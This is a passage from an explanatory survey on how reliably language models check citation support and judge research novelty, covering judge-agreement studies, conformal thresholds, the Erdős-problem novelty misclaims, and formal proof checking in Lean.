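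When the team had a model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence for most of the other 62%. Counting those, the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. In most of the failures, then, Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little rather than invented the claim. These failures matter to a doctor who wants to verify an answer from the quotation alone, but much less to one willing to open the guideline.

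The largest of these studies is by Seo and colleagues, who collected answers from ten models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They used a five-point scale to score how faithfully 761,495 sentences reflected the pages they cited, and counted scores of 1 or 2 as failures. On average, 30.6% of sentences failed, ranging from 12% to 45% across models.

### How well models judge support

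A model produced nearly all of these verdicts, so the rates are only as reliable as its judgement. When Goo and colleagues scored the same cited answers with five judges, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

The judges also assessed 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. These results, converted here into catch rates and false-alarm rates for unsupported claims, help explain the spread.

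| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

AttrScore, a small model trained to check citations, misses nearly half of the unsupported claims but rejects few sound ones. DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, catches almost all the unsupported claims but also rejects three-quarters of the sound ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the higher rate of unsupported claims reported by strict judges comes from false alarms.

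Strictness is only part of the difference. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, the published rates correspond to 13 flags from AttrScore, 20 from GPT-4o and 53 from DeBERTa-NLI. AttrScore and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92% of the sentences, but mostly because they both passed nearly everything. They agreed on only 5 flags. Goo and colleagues measure this with

agreement on flags = 2 × (sentences both judges flag) / (first judge's flags + second judge's flags)

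which here is 10/33, or 0.30. For the other two pairs of judges it was 0.27 and 0.30. If GPT-4o were simply a stricter version of AttrScore, its 20 flags would include all 13 of AttrScore's, and the figure would be 26/33, or 0.79. The judges therefore disagree about which citations are the worst, as well as about how many to reject.

A model judge can also call many claims fully supported when people do not. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked 15 researchers in AI and language processing to assess 80 claims from generated reports. The researchers could call a claim fully supported only if the cited excerpts supported every part of it. They agreed with the model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, or roughly 21 of the 80 claims, the model called the claim fully supported and the researcher did not. Some of the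 disagreement came from one system whose claims confused the researchers, and without that system agreement rose to 75%.

A more expensive model does not necessarily help either. Leung and colleagues tested eight model judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 citations, many with planted errors. The judges' agreement with the reference labels on factual support ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. Differences in F1 between judges were within the margin of error, although the most expensive model cost about 50 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. A panel of six models produced the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked every decision and settled disputes. On the disputed support verdicts, individual panel models matched the reviewer only 43% to 67% of the time.

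Other teams report much better agreement. In the medical study, the judge's kappa with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the 0.85 between the annotators. Seo and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority verdict of three people across their classification tasks. In the legal benchmark by Li and colleagues, the kappa between the judge's labels and an expert's was 0.82.

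The audit in GANDR falls between these results. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited (the model cited the wrong rule). Its labels matched the annotators' only 46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275, compared with 0.846 between annotators. The tool does much better when the last three labels are merged into a single flag, with 80% precision, 88% recall and an F1 score of 0.84.

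The test used an equal number of claims from each of the tool's four labels, so the tool had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. Among the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, the published rates imply that 88 were faulty and that the tool flagged 96, 77 of them correctly. Flagging all 131 would have given an F1 score of 0.80, so the tool's 0.84 is a modest improvement.

The same counts imply that 11 of the 35 claims the tool labeled supported were faulty. In ordinary use, presumably far more than a quarter of claims get that label, so missed faults would make up a larger share of all faults and the catch rate would probably be well below 88%. The flag is still more useful than the four-way label, but a lawyer shouldn't assume that an unflagged claim is safe.

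### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict may come from how the researchers chose their test items. Seo and colleagues and the medical researchers used stratified samples, which are often designed to include enough of each kind of verdict. Goo and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary output, where most citations appeared sound.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Take two judges that each catch 90% of unsupported citations and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. On a sample that is half supported and half unsupported, each has a kappa of 0.80 with the correct labels. Now give them 1,000 citations of which 50 are unsupported:

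- each judge flags 45 unsupported citations and 95 supported ones, or 140 in total;
- if their mistakes are independent, they both flag about 40 of the unsupported citations and 10 of the supported ones, or 50 in total;
- their agreement on flags is 2 × 50 / (140 + 140), or 0.36.

Two judges that look excellent on a balanced sample would therefore agree on flags only slightly more than Goo and colleagues' judges did. Real judges' mistakes are not independent, and shared mistakes would raise agreement without making the flags any better.

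Studies also define support differently. The legal benchmark gives full marks to a report that leaves out a minor condition, while the researchers in Hwang and colleagues' study had to reject a claim if any part lacked support. A judge that overlooks small omissions would therefore do well on the legal benchmark but look lenient in the Hwang study. Merging labels also affects measured agreement, and Li and colleagues' overall kappa rose from 0.82 to 0.87 when they compared scores, which counted "minor omission" and "consistent" as the same answer.

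The claims also differed in difficulty. Seo and colleagues' judge rated most citations as either fully supported or fabricated outright, and such cases are easy to tell apart. Leung and colleagues edited claims so that a single word might be wrong. The results for DeBERTa-NLI suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. It rejected 75% of the supported claims in the labelled scientific set but flagged only 18% of all citations in the ordinary output, so the ordinary claims must have been much easier for it to match to their sources.

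Agreement between a model and people also depends on who supplies the labels. The main legal expert had helped to write the rules that the model judge followed, and the annotators in the medical study were two of its authors. Both arrangements probably make agreement higher than it would be with outsiders. Agreement can be lower when the labelers have more expertise. Hwang and colleagues had specialists compare reports by how well the citations supported the claims. The model agreed with the specialists 63% of the time on questions near their field, and 53% of the time on questions they had written about their own research.

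Differences in subject may explain the remaining variation in results, since the explicit rules in statutes and clinical guidelines should be easier to compare with a claim than the findings of a research paper. This is a guess, because no study here changes the subject while keeping everything else the same. Figures such as "30% of citations are unsupported" can be compared only if the studies behind them used the same judge and the same definition of support.

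### A threshold with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an unreliable judge without trusting its verdicts. Many judges can score each citation from 0 (no support) to 1 (clear support), and a user can then flag every citation that scores at or below a threshold. The method, split-conformal calibration, chooses the threshold so that the flags catch a set share of the unsupported citations, such as 90%.

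It starts with n citations that people have already labelled as unsupported. The judge scores them, and the checker sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If a is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss, the threshold is the score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 99 and a = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 scores.

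To see why this works, suppose we add the score of a new unsupported citation to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new citation from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It falls below the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding up makes it at least 1 − a. Ties can only raise this probability, because the rule also flags a score equal to the threshold.

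The proof doesn't require the judge to be accurate. If its scores were random, the rule would still catch 90% of unsupported citations, but only by flagging about 90% of all citations.

The "+ 1" counts the new citation, and it matters when labels are scarce. With 25 labelled examples, k is 24 and the expected catch rate is 24/26, or 92%. Goo and colleagues measured the same rate, while a threshold set at the plain 90% mark of the 25 scores caught only 85%. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, so no threshold can guarantee a 90% catch rate and the only safe rule is to flag every citation.

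The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples. The threshold from a single set of 99 might catch 87% or 93%, since the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

The argument assumes that the old and new unsupported citations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so any of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one. This assumption fails if the labelled examples are easier to check than the citations the checker is later used on.

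Goo and colleagues found that a threshold set on easy examples can miss most hard ones. They set theirs using questions about research papers, where the unsupported examples were other passages from the same paper. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.42, chosen to catch 90% of them, did catch 90% of similar examples. But it caught only 37% of 71 scientific claims that the cited passages contradicted, which had an average score of 0.50. A threshold meant to catch 98% of the easy examples caught only 61% of the contradicted claims.

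Using the hard examples to set the threshold restores the 90% catch rate but raises the threshold to 0.83, at which the checker flags about 46% of all citations in ordinary output. The method puts no limit on false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 citations were unsupported and all 50 were this hard to catch, the checker would flag about 460 citations and be right about 45 of them. A person would have less to read, but nine out of ten flags would be wrong. As Goo and colleagues point out, real mistakes probably lie somewhere between the easy and hard examples, so the number of flags to review should also fall in between. With the easy threshold, the checker flagged only 3% to 6% of citations in reports from two research systems.

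The best labeled examples come from the system that the checker will monitor, and somebody has to find them. If 5% of that system's citations are unsupported, a person would need to read about 1,980 citations to collect 99 unsupported ones.

Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 citations that the judge has flagged, which is much quicker. But this leaves out the unsupported citations that the judge scored highly, which are the ones the judge is most likely to miss. The examples would again be too easy and the threshold too low. A random sample of all citations avoids this problem but takes longer to label. With either sample, the guarantee covers only the citations that the labellers called unsupported, and people make labelling mistakes too.

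### When the source is the problem

A citation can pass a perfect support check and still mislead, because the source may be wrong. If a blog claims that a herb cures migraine, a model that repeats the claim and cites the blog has represented its source faithfully. Goo and colleagues ran their judge on medical papers labelled yes or no according to each study's answer to its research question. The judge's verdicts had almost no relation to those labels (kappa 0.02). They regard this as the intended result, since the judge assesses support and cannot determine whether a conclusion is correct.

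A model that represents its sources accurately may still choose unsuitable ones. Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source suited the subject, so a personal blog counted as unsuitable for a medical question. They found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources least often, in 12% of citations, but 30% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42% of citations, but only 8% were to unsuitable sources. The two checks would therefore rank these models in opposite order.

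Sources also go out of date. One of the four guidelines in the medical study dates from 2019 and the others from 2025 and 2026. A quotation from the oldest could fully support advice that doctors no longer follow. This is easier to check in law, because databases record whether a statute is still in force, and Li and colleagues give only half marks for citing an expired one. Most scientific papers have no such record unless a journal has retracted or corrected them.

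The hardest problem to detect is selective citation. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug and two found a benefit. A report that cites only those two, and describes both accurately, will pass every check of its citations. The report and its sources might not mention the other eight trials, so a reviewer has to search the literature to find them. Checking whether an idea is new requires the same kind of search.

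## Checking that an idea is new

Whether an idea is new depends on what people already know. For instance, the panel of models in the example paragraph stopped being new when Verga and colleagues published it.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collects several fairly broad definitions of novelty. Under these definitions, an idea counts as new if it contains something nobody had thought of, combines known things in an untried way, or applies a known method in a new setting.

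Fluent prose is not evidence that an idea is new, because a model can describe something every specialist knows as smoothly as it describes a discovery. Unusual wording isn't evidence either, since calling the panel a "verdict lattice" would change its name but not the method. A new idea can also be worthless. For example, probably nobody has proposed weighting each critic's vote by the number of vowels in the model's name, but there is no good reason to do it.

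No search can rule out earlier work in other words or another field, and somebody still has to decide how much difference is enough.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke then announced solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more.

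Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Futurism's *Do the Math*, and Weil deleted the post. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper that solved the problem.

The model had done useful work by finding papers that Bloom had missed. People made the mistake of assuming that a problem listed as open was unsolved. A list of open problems records only what its keeper has come across, so it can't confirm that a solution is new.

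Other people soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes this episode and a larger search a few weeks later, in which a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of the problems it closed had already been solved.

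AI systems have nevertheless produced new mathematics in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. In August OpenAI announced ten more advances, including solutions to three other Erdős problems. The earlier episodes showed a weakness in judging whether a result was new, which is a different task from producing one. Judging novelty is also easier for a famous problem than for an obscure one, since mathematicians would probably have noticed an earlier solution to the unit distance problem.

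### Old methods under new names

An Erdős problem at least has a fairly stable statement to search for. A research proposal can describe the same method in countless ways.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists in language processing to look for copying in 50 research documents written by models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study, and the other 14 were showcase examples from two earlier projects. The specialists gave a 5 if the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a large part of it came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when it included cases in which the authors could not be reached.

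One showcase proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", follows the same steps as a 2023 paper. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, becomes a "resonance graph" in the proposal. Specialists in the earlier project missed the overlap when they scored proposals for novelty, but nobody had told them to suspect copying.

Telling reviewers to suspect copying can also lead to false accusations. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more, though the 24% figure accounts for this. The specialists did not examine any proposals written by people, so the study can't show that models copy more than researchers do. A score of 4 is open to dispute, since a new combination of two or three known methods can count as novel under the definitions above. Counting only scores of 5 leaves seven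 documents, or 14%.

To test whether models could detect such copying, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. The table shows the share that two models caught.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the paper it copied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

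Both models usually recognised the copy when the right paper was in the prompt. Most failures came from not finding the paper. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals the team tried them on.

Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results show how often the models caught copies but not how often they would wrongly flag original work. GPT-4o may also have scored better from memory because it wrote the disguised copies itself. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones search better, but a real proposal may be harder to trace than a rewrite of a single paper.

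### One question in four wordings

Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use a model to pick the most novel ones. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the model's judgment depends on the wording of the question.

The labels came from public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out passages in which a reviewer explicitly called a paper's contribution new or not new. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 47.

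A paper went into the novel group if most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. It also had to be accepted and have an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The lower-novelty group reversed all of these conditions. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, each given as an abstract without its experimental results. The wide gap between the groups should make the test easy, but they differ in general quality as well as novelty, so a judge could do well just by recognising a good paper.

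The team also wanted ideas written by a model, since novelty judges usually assess those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 of them, each in a single attempt and given only the name of a research area. No reviewer had rated these ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the human idea they paired it with, an assumption they call a weak label.

To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing which idea in each pair came from a model. The team chose mostly difficult cases, including 25 pairs on which Claude Opus 4.6 had disagreed with the label. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This strongly supports the assumption, but the check was small and rests on one person's opinion.

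Six models acted as judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each judge compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won. The table shows how often two of the judges picked the idea with the "novel" label, counting a tie as half right.

| Question in the prompt | GPT-5.4, two human ideas | GPT-5.4, human and generated | Claude Opus 4.6, two human ideas | Claude Opus 4.6, human and generated |
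|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more novel? (with a detailed definition) | 85.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| Reviewers judged one novel and the other not. Which one? | 85.4% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Which one is novel? | 78.2% | 45.8% | 75.6% | 86.0% |
| Reviewers judged one more novel than the other. Which one? | 81.2% | 62.7% | 81.5% | 86.7% |

When the sentence about conference reviewers was dropped, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell from nearly perfect to slightly worse than a coin toss. By the measure in Sternlicht and colleagues' main results, which counts ties as errors, it fell from 93.5% to 40.9%.

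Perhaps mentioning reviewers leads the model to pick the idea that resembles an accepted paper. Prose style alone doesn't explain the swing, which grew to 68 points when the team rewrote every idea as a short plan in a common format. The ideas may still differ in substance, for example in how specific they are. The professor dismissed one generated idea as a generic, shallow combination of known techniques.

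The instability doesn't depend on the weak labels. The two prompts gave different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs, and at most one verdict can be right for each of those pairs, whatever the true labels are. If a tie counts as an error, the two error rates add up to at least 55.8%, so at least one prompt was wrong on at least 27.9% of the pairs.

Claude Opus 4.6 got every generated pair right with one prompt wording, so models can sometimes separate these ideas very well. But without labels, nobody can tell which wording works on a new batch of ideas. Copying the best prompt from another model doesn't solve this, because the same change in wording often helped one judge and hurt another.

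The wording of the question matters when researchers compare two idea-generating systems. Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare its own ideas with those of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 won 38.3% of the pairs when the prompt gave the detailed definition, and 66.9% when it asked which idea reviewers had judged novel. Ties did not count as wins, which may explain part of the gap, but a developer could still have reported either figure.

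### Why searching and thinking longer helped so little

Whether an idea is new depends on earlier work, so showing judges related papers should help. Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts of related papers for each idea. When judges compared two ideas, the abstracts improved accuracy for only some of them, by at most 16 points.

They read ten cases in which seeing the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from right to wrong. In one, reviewers had praised an idea for combining two concepts, and GPT-5.4 had agreed. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients", an objection that would apply to any idea broken into small enough parts.

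The judge also made the opposite mistake. It had correctly rejected some generated ideas as collections of familiar parts, but then declared them novel because none of the five abstracts described the whole idea. Weil made the same error with Bloom's list. The prompt probably encouraged the judge's mistake by asking about novelty relative to the papers supplied.

A better search did not solve the problem. The team gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches and asked it to judge whether individual ideas were novel. It scored 0.78 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "novel" and "not novel" answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.11 higher when given the five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost. Two specialised novelty checkers also did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

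More reasoning made little difference. Cutting the judge models' reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. Telling the judges how different an idea must be to count as new helped more consistently. Without a warning against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods, all six got worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones.

### Two experts and two models

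*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) simplifies the task of assessing an idea by testing only research questions, without methods. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, covers 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed each paper's research questions from its contributions and the gaps its authors saw in earlier work. Other models then read the same earlier work and wrote five questions of their own.

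For 50 cases, two human experts judged whether the authors' question or GPT-5.5's best one was less obvious, without knowing which was which. They used the same scoring guide as two model judges.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

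The experts leaned toward the human questions, and the models leaned against them. But the two experts gave the same verdict in only 60% of cases. Given how often each expert gave each verdict, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.21. Expert 2 preferred the human questions in 28 cases to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the models' preference. In the main benchmark, the judge scores all six questions from 0 to 3, and GPT-5.5 wins if any of its five questions outscores the authors' one. If the judge scored at random, GPT-5.5 would win 68% of the time and the authors 7%. If the same rule was used for the table, Gemini's 82% is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, and DeepSeek's 52% is no evidence of it. The rule can't explain the experts' verdicts, because it could only have helped GPT-5.5.

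The experts explained their preference by saying that many of the generated questions sounded like research gaps but were narrow, amounting to a small change to one of the background papers. When the team asked Gemini to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale where 3 is the narrowest, it gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. So Gemini could detect the fault when the instructions named it, but didn't take it into account when scoring novelty.

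A comparison of wording would not have shown this. On two standard measures of similarity in meaning, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated questions were.

### "Somewhat novel"

Many judges give a score instead of choosing between two ideas. Schopf and Färber built a test of such scoring, called RINoBench, from 1,381 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still scored novelty with numbers. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed and converted the average score to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). A judge sees a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the submission cited.

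None of the seven models tested, including GPT-5 and o3, correctly identified any of the "not novel" ideas. Only 15 of the 277 test ideas were in that category, but the models also did badly on the other scores, mostly answering 3 or 4. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, 17.2 out of 100, which is below the 18.5 or so expected from picking one of the five scores at random.

The best of the seven models had an average error of 0.93, while answering 3 every time would give 0.86. This makes it less reassuring that, as Schopf and Färber note, the models were usually only about one point away from the human score.

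Yet the reasons the models gave were much better than their scores. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and it rarely invented any. It may have covered so many partly because it wrote at length, since it also made many points that the reviewers hadn't. Somebody who lists every similarity and difference will cover most of a reviewer's points, but still has to decide which ones matter.

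In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) ran the test on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro recognised some of the "not novel" ideas, but the other five models still recognised none. No model scored above 17.1 overall.

Their remedy is to have a small statistical classifier, trained on ideas that people had scored, choose the score instead of the model. The model first reasons about the idea in words. When it finishes, the classifier takes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and predicts a score from it. The model then writes a justification to match that score.

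This method beat the best alternative for each of nine open models by a relative 22.3% on average, but its scores were still low, between 20.0 and 25.2. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden states contain a more accurate judgement than their answers do. The hidden states do seem to contain something useful, because ordinary fine-tuning did worse even though it also trains on human scores. That makes it less likely that the classifier has only learned how ICLR reviewers give scores. The method needs access to a model's internals, so customers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 can't use it.

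Language models also tend not to give low scores outside computer science. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses. These had been generated by 26 models from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three models from 2025 served as judges and rated hypotheses on the same scale from 1 to 9.

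The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists', never above 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. When models compared two hypotheses side by side, they agreed with the scientists on novelty 53% to 61% of the time, and their preferences changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning, much as in the ICLR test.

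The model judges also rated the generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On average, DeepSeek R1 gave the generated hypotheses 7.3 and the authors' 6.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. This may reflect a general preference for text written by models. The survey can't show that the judges were wrong, though, because the scientists rated only the generated hypotheses and knew that a model had written them.

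Training on human ratings helped here as well. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. It was right about novelty 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. They compare this with the 61% agreement they found between conference reviewers, but the comparison is rough because those reviewers assessed whole papers rather than single hypotheses.

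### How good the human verdicts are

All these studies score the models against people's judgments, but people disagree about novelty. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 papers and found that their conclusions about novelty matched 62.8% of the time and their reasoning 65.1%. For one paper, half the reviewers looked at the method and the others at its application, and they reached opposite conclusions. For a protein design paper, only the reviewers who knew the field's history recognised an old technique.

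The labels can also measure the wrong thing. The ICLR review forms behind RINoBench combined "novelty and significance" in one rating, so a new but unimportant idea would get a low score, and a model that correctly rated it as new would lose marks.

Afzal and colleagues built a system that does better than the reviewers on their measures. It extracts a paper's claims, searches for related work, organises what it finds and compares each claim with the closest earlier papers. On 182 papers, its reasoning matched a human review 86.5% of the time and its conclusion matched 75.3% of the time. In RINoBench, reasoning also matched more often than conclusions, but the gap was much larger.

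These results may be inflated, because GPT-4.1 ran the system, rewrote the human reviews into a standard form and judged whether the system's assessments matched them. The team also designed the prompts by studying reviews of the same 182 papers. In a separate check, three PhD students preferred the system's assessment to a human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie, which suggests it was at least competitive. But its performance depended mostly on the prompt. With a naive prompt, its conclusions matched the reviewers' only 24.7% of the time.

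Its mistakes also tended towards approval. It was more favourable than the human review in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. Compared with another human reviewer, a human reviewer was more favourable in 6.7% of cases and less favourable in 15.0%.

A small calculation shows how much noisy labels could matter. Imagine that every paper either is or isn't novel enough, and that each reviewer independently gets this right with probability q. Two reviewers then agree with probability

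q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.628 gives a q of about 0.75. Even a perfect judge would then agree with a single reviewer only about 75% of the time, which is close to what the system achieved. This calculation assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, which real reviewers don't, but a judge with 75% agreement might still be much better than it looks.

Disagreement among human reviewers is a less convincing explanation for the other failures. RINoBench and the ICLR 2026 test kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. And a model that gives opposite answers to the same question must be wrong at least once, however much people disagree.

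### Asking for the earlier work

If a model names an earlier paper with the same idea, a person can open the paper and compare it with the new idea. GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions and DeepMind's nine were useful for this reason, and the test with disguised proposals suggests that models make the comparison fairly well once they have the right paper. Asking a model for the closest earlier papers, and which parts of the idea each one contains, therefore makes more sense than asking it whether the idea is new.

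The search will be weakest when authors don't cite the earlier work because they have never heard of it or have disguised it, and these are the cases where the search matters most. Afzal and colleagues' system finds related work partly by looking at the papers the authors cite. When the team left those papers out and relied on keywords, only 32% of the ten top-ranked papers stayed the same.

Checking an idea for mistakes does not show whether it is new. Price gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot and asked it to look for mistakes. That may catch a faulty proof, but even a flawless proof of problem 333 would come 48 years after Erdős's own solution. After the embarrassment over problem 333, Barreto asked the site's other users to search the literature more thoroughly. Quanta Magazine reports that when he and Price posted a solution to problem 728 in January 2026, nobody could find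 an earlier proof.

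## What proof checkers and tests can settle

When Price asked a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for mistakes in a proof, the answer was still a model's opinion. For some proofs and programs, another program can do the checking instead. Mathematicians use proof assistants, which check every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

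### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Somebody first has to write the theorem in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of a theorem that if a number n is odd, then n × n is odd too, where "odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. So far this is only a statement, and Lean accepts statements as well formed whether or not they are true.

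To prove it, a person or a model has to supply a whole number m for which n × n = 2m + 1. Multiplying out gives

n × n = (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so m = 2k² + 2k works. Lean expands the argument into elementary steps, and the kernel, a small program at its core, checks each one. If the author had written 2k² − 2k by mistake, the equation would fail for every k except 0, and the kernel would reject the proof.

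The kernel does not process any explanation around the proof, so the author model's fluency makes no difference. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes formal proofs one of the best uses for language models. Nonsense from a model does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A formal proof contains everything needed to check its validity, so the kernel needs no outside evidence, unlike a critic that has to decide whether Hallworth and Perić exist.

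Until recently, writing proofs this way was too slow for most mathematics. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Readers of such a proof have to trust the kernel instead of the author. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that can let the kernel accept a proof of something false. One safeguard, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean*, is to export the proof and check it with a separate program. A false proof would then pass both checks only if each program had a bug that let it through.

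A Lean file can also contain gaps. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that if a minor result contains a single "sorry", everything built on it still passes the check. An axiom is a statement the kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in an audit of one software proof. An author who adds the theorem itself as an axiom has therefore proved nothing. However, Lean can list what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

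"Checked in Lean" is therefore a claim that somebody has to confirm by running the code, which can be hard when a proof is very long. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena, a blog about Lean, to look at its 13-million-line proof, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on that machine.

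### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

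Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A wrong sign is the sort of mistake that Lean's kernel rejects. If the model had tried to write the withdrawn proofs in Lean, it would have had to repair the argument or give up.

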